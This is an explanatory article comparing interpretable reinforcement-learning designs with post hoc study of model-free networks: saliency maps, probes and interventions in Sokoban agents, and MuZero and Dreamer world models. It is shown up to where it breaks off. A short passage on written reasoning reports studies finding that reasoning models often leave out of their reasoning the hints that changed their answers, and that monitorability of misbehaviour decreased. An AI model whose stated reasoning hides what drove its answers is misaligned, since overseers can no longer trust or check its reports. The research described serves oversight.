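# Which reinforcement-learning approaches produce interpretable agents: model-based, hierarchical, symbolic and program-synthesis methods compared with model-free deep learning

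## What would make a reinforcement-learning agent interpretable?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), chooses an action, and gets back a number (the reward) and a new state. It isn't told which action was right and must work that out from the rewards, though a good action may be rewarded only many steps later. The best-known agents, which play Go and video games or control robots, choose their actions with deep neural networks. These networks can perform very well, but a person who examines one finds thousands or millions of numbers and no evident reason for any particular move. Interpretable reinforcement learning is the effort to build agents whose decisions a person can inspect.

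### The parts of an agent

A very small example can illustrate the standard vocabulary. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) study a square divided into four cells, with x running from 0 on the left to 2 on the right and y from 0 at the bottom to 2 at the top. The agent knows the coordinates of its cell and can move up, down, left or right. The goal is the bottom-right cell, and the agent stays there once it arrives. Actions outside the goal earn nothing. Suppose each action taken in the goal earns 1, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was.

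The agent's training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ is the reward for the action after that, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following that policy. In the goal, the agent receives a reward of 1 on every step forever, so the value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The two cells next to the goal are one move away, and that move earns no reward, so under the best policy each has a value of 0.99 × 100 = 99. The top-left cell is two moves away and has a value of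 0.99 × 99 = 98.01.

Some agents also have a world model, a component that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. Model-free agents have no such component and learn a policy or action values directly from experience. (An action value is the return expected from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards.) Q-learning is a standard model-free method, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives its update rule. The agent keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took a little towards a target, which is the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. If all the estimates start at zero and each update covers a tenth of the distance to the target, the first action in the goal raises its estimate to 0.1. The next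 time the agent moves right from the bottom-left cell, the estimate for that move rises to 0.0099. Over thousands of steps the two estimates approach 100 and 99, but the agent never records where a move leads.

A table of estimates works for four cells, but camera images and continuous measurements have too many possible states to list, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. Even a modest network for this grid, with two hidden layers of 64 units, x and y as inputs, and a score for each of the four moves as output, has 4,612 adjustable numbers. The network could steer the agent perfectly around the grid, but someone who read all of those numbers would learn almost nothing from them.

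### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

One response to such a network is to avoid it by restricting the decision rule to a form that a person can inspect, which makes the agent interpretable by design. The other is to keep the network and explain it after training, which is called post hoc explanation. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "interpretability" for the first approach and calls the second "explainability". Others use the terms more loosely. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on both approaches and found no consensus on how to classify them.

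A post hoc explanation may not match what the agent computes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model, trained to produce explanations like those human players had given, puts the strategy into words. Nothing in that training checks the words against the first model's computation, so an explanation can be plausible but wrong. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) points out that heat maps indicate which parts of an image mattered to a decision, but not why.

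Lipton does see an advantage in explaining an opaque model's decisions afterwards, because the model keeps all of its performance. He adds that people explain their own decisions this way too, since how someone decides may have little to do with how they explain it.

Distillation means training a simpler policy to imitate a trained network. If the simpler policy then replaces the network, reading its rule shows how the agent chooses its actions. If the network keeps acting and the simpler policy is used only to explain it, the explanation will be wrong wherever the imitation is imperfect.

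### Which part, and how much of it, a person can read

A person may be able to understand some parts of an agent and not others. Glanois and colleagues sort these parts into three groups: the inputs, the models of transitions and rewards, and the decision-making. In the grid, the inputs are x and y, which a person can understand. If a camera image replaced them, the condition "x ≤ 1" would become a condition on thousands of pixel brightnesses, although the agent would behave exactly as before. The transition and reward models cover where each move leads and which cell gives a reward. Decision-making covers the policy and the values.

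In one of the survey's examples, nobody can interpret the agent's inputs, but a person can follow its reward model and decision rule step by step. Glanois and colleagues conclude that asking whether a whole agent is interpretable yields little insight, and that it makes more sense to ask about each component separately. They also think the answer depends on who is asking, because an engineer, an end user and a legislator need different things. They seem right, so a paper that announces an "interpretable agent" is usually making a claim about one component.

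Lipton's strictest notion of transparency is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. He distinguishes the work needed to compute a single output from the size of the whole model. The difference is large for decision trees, which test one feature after another until they reach an answer. A full tree ten tests deep contains 1,023 tests and 1,024 possible outcomes, but any single answer uses only ten tests. A person could therefore work out the agent's next action in a minute without understanding its policy.

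Lipton denies that trees, rule lists or linear formulas are inherently interpretable, because a very deep tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. He was writing about models that make one-off predictions. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) applies both versions to policies and proposes ways to measure them.

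### One behaviour in five forms

An agent that behaves perfectly in the four-cell grid can store its behaviour in several ways, which differ a good deal in how much a reader can learn from them. The first is a table of action values.

| Cell | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 97.03 | 98.01 | 97.03 | 98.01 |
| Top right | 98.01 | 99 | 97.03 | 98.01 |
| Bottom left | 97.03 | 98.01 | 98.01 | 99 |
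| Bottom right (goal) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The agent takes the action with the largest value in the row. The table also shows how much value a mistake loses, which is one or two points here because a wrong move wastes one or two steps. In the top-left cell, right and down are equally good. The table does not show which future rewards add up to each value. A value of 99 could mean that the agent is one step from a cell that gives a reward of 1 for ever, or that it is in a cell that gives 0.99 for ever. A reader needs to know the grid to tell which.

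An agent that combines a world model with search stores sixteen predictions about where each move leads, plus the fact that the bottom-right cell gives a reward. A reader can compare these predictions with the real grid. To choose an action in the top-left cell, the agent can try all 64 sequences of three moves inside the model. Eight of them earn a reward, and each of the eight begins with right then down, or down then right. However, no rule for choosing actions is written down, so working out one action by hand means going through the search. Which of the two tied routes the agent takes depends on how the search breaks ties.

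The same behaviour also splits into two subtasks. "Reach the right-hand column" can start in either left-hand cell, always moves right, and stops once x is above 1. "Go down to the goal" starts in the right-hand column and always moves down. Researchers call such a subtask an option. It has its own policy, a set of states where it may start, and a condition for stopping. A reader who knows which option is running knows the purpose of the current move, which the value table does not show. This relies on the label accurately describing the policy, and here a person wrote both. According to Saulières, researchers developed such hierarchies for performance and generalisation. Of the 20 hierarchical works he lists among readable policies, 12 focus on interpretability.

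Kohler, Akrour and Preux store the behaviour as a decision-tree policy with a single test, which sends the agent right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise. This rule is the whole policy, so the two versions of simulatability coincide. It also shows that the agent's choice depends only on whether x ≤ 1, not on its height in the grid. A tree that sends the agent right if y ≤ 1 and down otherwise works just as well.

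Eight policies are optimal in this grid, because two moves are equally good in the top-left cell and all four are equally good at the goal. Only these two of the eight fit into a tree with one test. All eight earn the same return, so an algorithm that maximises return alone does not favour the readable ones. Even this tiny tree is hard to learn by reinforcement. The tree also leaves out the goal and the reward, so a reader can see what the agent will do but not whether it is a good idea.

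A programmatic policy, meaning a policy written as a program, can close part of that gap:

```
repeat forever:
    if x < goal_x:
        go right
    else:
        go down
```

With `goal_x` set to 1.5, this does exactly what the first tree does, but the test now compares two named quantities, so the reader can see why the boundary lies where it does. The agent moves right until it is level with the goal. Code is not always this clear. In their 2025 paper on distillation, Kohler and colleagues print a short program for MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The program calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest. The first score is 0.969 times the position minus 30.830 times the velocity plus 0.575. A reader can calculate the next action by hand, but it is harder to see why those coefficients make the car climb the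 hill.

### What people want to do with an interpretable agent

Lipton observes that people ask for interpretability when the score a model was trained on doesn't capture everything they care about. The reinforcement-learning literature mentions several practical uses for interpretability, and the five forms don't serve them all equally well.

The simplest use is predicting the agent. For the next action the tree is hard to beat. Predicting where the agent will be ten steps later is harder, because each action changes the state in which the agent takes the next one. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021)

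 gives this dependence as one reason why interpretability is generally harder here than in ordinary supervised learning. The reader of a tree needs a picture of the environment as well, and a world model supplies one.

A second use is finding the agent's mistakes before they do harm. In the four-cell paper, Kohler and colleagues show a faulty tree, the same size as the good one, that moves the agent right if x ≤ 1 and left otherwise. An agent that follows it from the bottom row earns the full 99 or 100, but one that starts in the top row moves back and forth between the two cells forever and earns nothing. Someone who tested the tree only from the bottom row would see perfect scores, but someone who read it would notice at once that it has no "down" action.

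People also want to verify policies formally, which means proving by computation that a policy has a stated property in every state of a given region. For example, "the agent never moves left" holds for the good tree at every point of the square, because neither of its two endings is "left". With only four states, one could instead check each state, even for the network, but that no longer works when the coordinates are continuous. To prove other properties, such as that the agent reaches the goal within two moves, one must also know where each move leads.

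The agents differ most in how they can be corrected. Suppose the goal moves to the top-right cell. All sixteen numbers in the value table are now wrong. In the tree, one word has to change, from "down" to "up", and in the hierarchy only the second subtask needs replacing. Both repairs require a person who knows what the agent should do instead. With a world model, the person only has to enter the goal's new position, and the search finds the new route. There is no obvious place to make the change in the network of 4,612 numbers, so somebody would have to retrain it.

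## What can be learned about a model-free network after it is trained?

A model-free deep network is the baseline for judging the interpretable designs. Anyone who keeps such a network instead of distilling it into a decision tree has to study it after training, and some methods of study work much better than others.

### Why the weights contain no reasons

Sokoban is a puzzle video game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network to play Sokoban with actor-critic, a standard model-free method. The network's actor output scores each possible move, and its critic output estimates the value of the current state.

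Suppose the critic's estimate for the current state is 8 and the agent pushes a box onto a target. The agent receives a reward of 1, minus 0.01 for taking a step, and the critic's estimate for the new state is 7.5. With the discount factor of 0.97 that Bush and colleagues used, the move is worth 0.99 + 0.97 × 7.5 = 8.265, which is 0.265 more than the critic's first estimate. In the simplest version of the method, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to make this move more likely in the first state and to raise the critic's estimate for that state towards 8.265.

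After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3% of a set of levels it had never seen. By then each weight was the sum of a huge number of small corrections from different levels, and the algorithm kept no record of what each correction was for. A network that looks ahead earns the same reward as one that relies on many reflexes if both make the same moves, so good play alone can't show which kind of network training produced.

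### Heat maps and the tunnel in Breakout

Saliency maps are a popular way to look for the reasons for an agent's actions. A saliency map is a heat map laid over the agent's input to show which parts affected its output. One method blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the network's scores change, and repeats this across the image. Other methods calculate how sensitive the scores are to each pixel, or cover whole objects.

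In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested what conclusions saliency maps can support. One of their examples is Breakout, an Atari game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a well-known account, trained agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it to reach the bricks at the top. The saliency map of one frame seemed to confirm this because it brightly highlighted the tunnel.

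If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this in a version of the game that let them rearrange the objects. When they mirrored the brick pattern so that the tunnel appeared on the other side, the bright area didn't follow. It still didn't follow when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well, so the relative positions of the three objects couldn't explain the original map.

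This doesn't prove that the agent ignores tunnels, since it may have learned to use a tunnel on one side only. But nobody could have told these possibilities apart by looking at the first map. One reason is that blurring a patch produces an image the game would never show, and the network's response to it may have little to do with how it handles real frames. Blurring also changes pixels, while the explanation is about tunnels and aiming.

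Researchers rarely ran such checks. Among 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and these made 46 claims. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with any further experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses, which then need a separate test.

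Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to build that test into the method. They add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to one object, such as the paddle, and average the result over 50 game frames. The frames stay the same throughout training, so any change in the totals must come from the network. They then compare agents trained in different ways and check whether a difference in saliency goes with a difference in behaviour, for instance when they change the colour of the bricks. This is a clear improvement on inspecting a few frames by eye, but Beylier and colleagues accept that the totals alone can't establish whether the policy uses a feature. Even a reliable total for the paddle doesn't show what the agent does with the paddle's position.

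### Finding a plan inside a Sokoban agent

The Sokoban agent offers the strongest evidence that researchers can learn more than this. Its network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is model-free but behaves as if it plans. At Sokoban, DRC agents outperform MuZero, which searches with a learned world model, and they solve more levels when made to stand still for a few steps before their first move. Sophisticated reflexes might produce the same behaviour without planning, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's internals.

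The network has three layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. It updates this memory three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent stores its plan square by square, and they defined two concepts to test this. The first is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square (up, down, left, right or never). The second is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Both describe future moves, so the researchers could label the squares only after watching the agent finish a level.

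Bush and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a chosen concept from a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer and had just 160 weights, so it had little capacity to compute a plan by itself. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw contents of the square.

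Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the real pushes and raises few false alarms. In the second layer, the probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four push directions. The comparison probes scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. For the agent's own movements, the third-layer probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84.

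The comparison slightly favors the network, because a probe given only one square of the board can't locate the boxes. Giving the probes the eight surrounding squares too raised the comparison scores for box pushes to about 0.4, still far below the roughly 0.93 that probes on the second layer reached with the same wider view. So the network had combined information from across the board and stored something close to its future moves at each square.

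Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores an ordered list of its next ten actions. Probes for "the action in n steps" did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, despite having 64 times as many weights. The plan seems to record what will happen at each place rather than at each time.

### Watching the plan form, and changing it

Drawing the probes' outputs as arrows on the board shows how the plan develops. In one level, the agent first plans to push a box down into a corridor and along it to the nearest target. This can't work, because the box would block the corridor and the agent couldn't get behind it to push it sideways. Within a few updates, the arrows switch to a longer route that works. In other levels, chains of arrows grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, a method called bidirectional search. The agent appears to extend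 several chains at once. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it fifteen extra updates, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate.

These pictures come from chosen examples, many in levels that the researchers designed for the purpose. The more important test was whether changing the plan would change the behaviour. A probe holds a list of 32 weights, w, for each direction. Adding that list to the memory g at one square,

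g′ = g + w,

should make the network represent the square as if that direction were part of its plan. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one, and counted how often the agent solved the level the long way.

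| Vectors added to the memory | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, from trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, from trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about the same size as the real ones. They succeeded surprisingly often, and for the agent's route their success rate varied widely from one set to another, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough. Still, the real vectors succeeded much more often in every layer. The probes read box pushes most accurately from the second layer, but changing them works best in the third. Being able to read something from a layer therefore doesn't reliably show how much the agent's behaviour depends on it there.

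Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder version of the test. They trained their own DRC network, with 1.29 million weights, and tested interventions on ordinary levels from a hard collection instead of purpose-built ones. Their box probe reached an F1 of 0.86, but changing a planned push redirected the agent only 49.3% of the time on average. Many of the failures seem to have been cases where the new push would have got the box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when any of the three alternative directions counted as a success. For the agent's own movements, it was 20.7% even by this looser criterion.

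Taufeeque and colleagues also disagreed about the word "search" in their 2024 study, reserving it for producing several plans, evaluating each one and choosing the best. They were sure that the network has a plan that drives its behaviour, but they couldn't find anywhere that the network stored the value of a plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense.

### Path channels and plan extension kernels

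Probes can find a plan without explaining how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the same trained network. Each of its three layers has a memory made up of 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 hold parts of the plan, which they named path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that a box that reaches this square will go right. The plan can therefore be read directly from these channels, without a probe.

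A network of this kind computes each new number from the old numbers around it, using a small grid of weights, called a kernel, that is the same at every square. Some of the kernels that connect the path channels have a simple pattern. If the "right" channel is active at one square, a plan extension kernel activates it at the next square to the right. Another kernel extends the path in reverse, so that it can also grow backward from a target. Other kernels make turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the straight ones, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.

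If a box has to go two squares down and two squares right, the network first activates its "down" channels around the box and its "right" channels just before the target. The kernels then extend both pieces of the route one square at a time until they join. If two routes are possible, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes divide, and only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

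The same kernels handle dead ends. In one large level, a path growing backward from the target went straight past a junction, turned, and hit a wall. Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels, and the kernels carried these back along the path, erasing it until the other branch at the junction could take over. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the erasing stopped and the network drew its path through the wall.

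To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the memory held in the path channels at each step, and the share of medium-difficulty levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they wiped the 37 non-path channels, and by 41.3% when they wiped a random 37 of the path channels. They also edited the channels directly to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the 2024 probes. They attribute the difference to probes also putting weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that hold only the next action worked more than 98% of the time, but this is less of an achievement because those channels are so close to the output.

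The best evidence that Taufeeque and colleagues understood the mechanism is that they could use it to predict odd behaviour. They found no preference for short routes in the path channels, even though each step reduces the agent's reward. The network usually chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner. So they started the network off with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer one. They also found a way to repair a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where paths faded before they reached the target. Multiplying one group of weights by 1.2 raised the largest zigzag level the network could solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25, with no retraining.

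These results also make the distinction between model-free and model-based agents less clear. A kernel that activates the square a move leads to, and a negative number where a wall blocks the move, together amount to part of a world model. "Model-free" describes how the network was trained, and such training can still produce a network that predicts the effects of its actions.

Twenty-one channels still have no clear meaning, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes makes it change its plan needlessly. An automatic version of their labelling found similar channels and kernels in four more networks of the same design. All three Sokoban studies share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, so they aren't fully independent.

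### How much the grid helped

Much of this success depends on the network's layout, which has a separate piece of memory for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues could therefore guess where the plan for a square would be and check with a tiny probe. The layout also suits the rules of Sokoban, because what happens at a square depends on its neighbours. Bush and colleagues expect their method to work on other kinds of agent, but they doubt that concepts would have such convenient locations in networks such as the fully connected ones that control simulated robots. There, a researcher would have to probe a whole layer at once.

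The researchers also tested a ResNet, a common type of image network with no memory from one step to the next. Its plan for the boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth of its 24 blocks, and its plan for the agent's own movements up to about the sixteenth, which suggests that it plans the pushes before the movements. In another test, a DRC agent played a small version of Pac-Man. The original concept of where the agent will step next didn't show up clearly. After some experimenting, the researchers found a version limited to the next 16 steps, but they couldn't tell whether the agent stored the directions of those steps or only the squares.

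Both variations still have a grid, so the method remains untested on a planning agent without one. The Pac-Man result also points to a more general limit, which is that a probe can find only what researchers thought to look for. The same limit applies to other researchers' probes for chess concepts in AlphaZero. A person who knows Sokoban can guess what a plan must contain, but this will be harder for a task that people understand less well than the agent does.

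### Written reasoning

Many language models trained by reinforcement learning write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning without a probe, so these models might seem to avoid the problem. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's changes of plan with the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which includes corrections of earlier mistakes.

The trace is also part of how the model reaches its answer, since each new word depends on the words before it. But the model computes each word with a large network, and the trace doesn't record that computation. If training rewards only the final answer, the trace need not include everything that influenced that answer.

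Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. More reinforcement learning on final answers at first increased how often the reasoning mentioned the hints, but the improvement soon levelled off. In September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* that monitorability had decreased, meaning that it had become harder for an overseer to detect misbehaviour from evidence such as a model's written reasoning.

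## Does a learned world model explain what an agent does?

Researchers had to extract the Sokoban network's plan from its memory. An agent with a separate world model seems to need less of this work, because a person can check what the model predicts will follow each action. This was easy in the four-cell grid, where the model was a list of sixteen predictions about x and y. In larger tasks the world model is usually a neural network too. How much it explains depends on how the agent uses it and what it learned to predict.

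Agents use neural world models in two main ways. MuZero searches with its model before every move, so the model's predictions contribute to each decision. Dreamer trains a policy network on experience simulated by its model. When Dreamer acts, the policy network picks an action from the model's summary of the situation without simulating future steps, so the decision is about as opaque as a model-free agent's.

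### One decision in a search tree

MuZero is based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero doesn't learn a world model, because its programmers gave it the rules of each game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with a learned model to create MuZero. It matched AlphaZero at all three games and set a record across 57 Atari games.

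MuZero has three networks. The representation network turns recent observations, such as video frames, into a block of numbers called a latent state. The dynamics network takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The prediction network takes a latent state, estimates its value, and gives each action a probability, called the prior.

Before each move, MuZero builds a tree that starts from the current latent state and branches with each possible action. The method is Monte Carlo tree search. It adds one new state to the tree per simulation, and MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts at the root and repeatedly follows the action with the highest score:

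score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √ΣN / (1 + N(a)) × (1.25 + ln((ΣN + 19,653) / 19,652))

Here Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after action a, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is the prior, N(a) is the number of simulations that have taken action a, and ΣN is the total for all actions from that state. The last bracket stays close to 1.25 in a search of this size. The formula gives higher scores to actions that have led to good values, and adds a bonus for actions with a high prior and few visits.

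Suppose a player has two candidate moves, A and B, and the search has run 16 simulations. The numbers here are invented.

| | A, after 16 | B, after 16 | A, after 17 | B, after 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior P | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Visits N | 12 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Average value Q | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Bonus | 0.269 | 0.300 | 0.278 | 0.258 |
| Score | 0.869 | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.788 |

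Move A has the higher average value, but B has the higher score because the search has tried it less. The seventeenth simulation therefore follows B until it reaches a leaf, a state that isn't yet in the tree. The prediction network gives this leaf a value of 0.33. In a board game, the search includes this value directly in B's average, which becomes (4 × 0.58 + 0.33) / 5 = 0.53. B's score drops, and the next simulation tries A.

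When the search ends, MuZero uses the visit counts to choose a move. If A had 600 visits and B had 200, choosing in proportion to the counts would mean playing A 75% of the time. A temperature setting, T, can sharpen this preference by raising each count to the power 1/T. Late in Atari training, T is 0.25, which would turn the 3:1 ratio into 81:1.

### Where the tree stops explaining

The tree shows which alternatives the search considered, how many simulations each one received, and what values and replies it predicted. These visit counts produced the move, so the tree isn't a post hoc explanation. Someone who asks why the agent rejected B can follow that branch to the leaf valued at 0.33.

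The explanation ends at the 0.33. A network produced both that number and the prior of 0.70, and neither comes with a reason. The search has replaced one opaque estimate for the current position with hundreds for later positions.

The prior can also affect the visit counts more than a reader of the tree might expect. If A and B always returned equal values, the formula would still divide the visits about 70 to 30, because the priors are 0.70 and 0.30. The tree would add nothing to the policy network's initial preference, even though it would look like a careful comparison. This may often be nearly true in Atari, where Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero plays well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone. Its Atari scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations. In Go, longer searches kept improving play, so the tree probably explains more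 of the decision there.

The search can also be far too large for anyone to read, even in a program that examines relatively few positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a conventional chess program. In practice, people look at the main line and a few alternatives, which are a summary of the computation.

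### Latent states that need not resemble anything

Every position in AlphaZero's chess tree follows from the rules, so a chess player can set it up on a board. The nodes of MuZero's tree are latent states, and their numbers have no such meaning. The reason lies in the training. MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first observation, and runs the dynamics network forward for five steps using the actions that the agent really took. It then adds up the errors at each step:

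loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a small penalty on large weights

The predicted rewards should match the ones the agent received, the predicted values how the game went on, and the predicted policy the visit counts from the search. No term in the loss compares the latent state with the real state of the game, so any code that yields the right three predictions works equally well. If the floor of the four-cell grid changed colour in every game, the latent states could leave the colour out, because no reward depends on it. The codes for the four cells could be arbitrary too, as long as "right" from the bottom-left code led to a code with a value of 100. Schrittwieser and colleagues wanted this freedom, because a model that doesn't have to reconstruct the screen has much less to learn.

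MuZero also searches without the rules. AlphaZero removes illegal moves throughout the tree and stops at the end of the game, whereas MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root and can search past the end. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into images, to make the consequences visible. They used it to draw part of a search tree for Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game.

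Some nodes in MuZero's search tree represented impossible positions. In one, a stone was placed on an occupied point, and in another, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoder produced blurry boards for these nodes, but the value still favoured Black after White's late "win". Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. MuZero can therefore search through positions that could never occur and still get useful value estimates, which is fine for playing but confusing for anyone who reads the tree as a series of imagined boards.

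### Models that can display their predictions

Unlike MuZero, Dreamer trains its world model to reconstruct the agent's observations from the latent state, so a person can watch the model's predictions as a video. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of the third version on more than 150 tasks. In that version, the world model also predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode will continue. Given five frames from a maze and the full sequence of actions, it generated the next 45 frames.

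This display doesn't seem to reduce performance. When Hafner and colleagues stopped different parts of the training from shaping the latent states, they found that Dreamer depended mostly on reconstruction and less on predicting rewards and values. However, *MuDreamer* (2024) presents a variant that learns without reconstruction, so the approach doesn't require a decoder.

The video decoded from Dreamer's world model is a forecast. Dreamer's policy network learns from imagined sequences of latent states and never sees the decoded frames. Running the policy inside the model and decoding the result would show where the agent will probably go next. That would be useful for catching a mistake early, but it would not show how the network chose its first action.

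The frames may also contain things that don't matter to the agent. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that latent states trained only for reconstruction may preserve irrelevant detail. The frames may also leave out something the agent uses. Guei and colleagues' decoder failed to draw the ball in Breakout, even when it worked from the current observation. Yet that agent scored about 359 points, compared with 383 for an agent trained without a decoder, and it probably couldn't have done so without tracking the ball. The decoder probably left the ball out because it covers so few pixels that omitting it barely increases the reconstruction error.

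Decoded predictions also get worse the further ahead the model predicts. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were still good after a few steps but blurry after 20, and in the Atari games small moving objects blurred sooner. Guei and colleagues trained their model on five-step predictions, but a Go search with 400 simulations goes about 15 steps deep on average. Training with a decoder also pushes the latent states to resemble the board or screen, so these findings may not fully apply to the original MuZero, which was trained without one.

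Averaging partly offsets MuZero's bad predictions. If each leaf's value is the true value plus an error, Q contains the average error, and overestimates can cancel underestimates. Guei and colleagues found this in Go, where averages over many steps were much more accurate than single predictions. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because the errors accumulated instead. Even when the average at the root is reliable, an explanation such as "B fails because it leads to this position" may not be, because it relies on an individual leaf.

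Probes can examine a world model without relying on the images it generates. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied them to IRIS and DIAMOND, two models that predict the frames of Atari games. In Pong, linear probes found the ball's position with an R² of at least 0.95 in both models, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. In Breakout, they reached 0.85 and 0.81 for the ball's horizontal position but only 0.58 and 0.57 for its vertical position.

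Zhang then shifted the activations in IRIS along the probes' directions, and larger shifts changed the model's predictions more. This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban interventions because Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way, and reported no comparison with random directions. The experiments also covered only the world models, so they don't show whether a policy trained with one of them uses the ball's position.

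### Asking about moves the agent would not make

People often want to know why an agent didn't do something else. With a world model, they can try the other action in the model and see what it predicts. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) give good reason to be careful with such predictions. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a simulated lunar landing, and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

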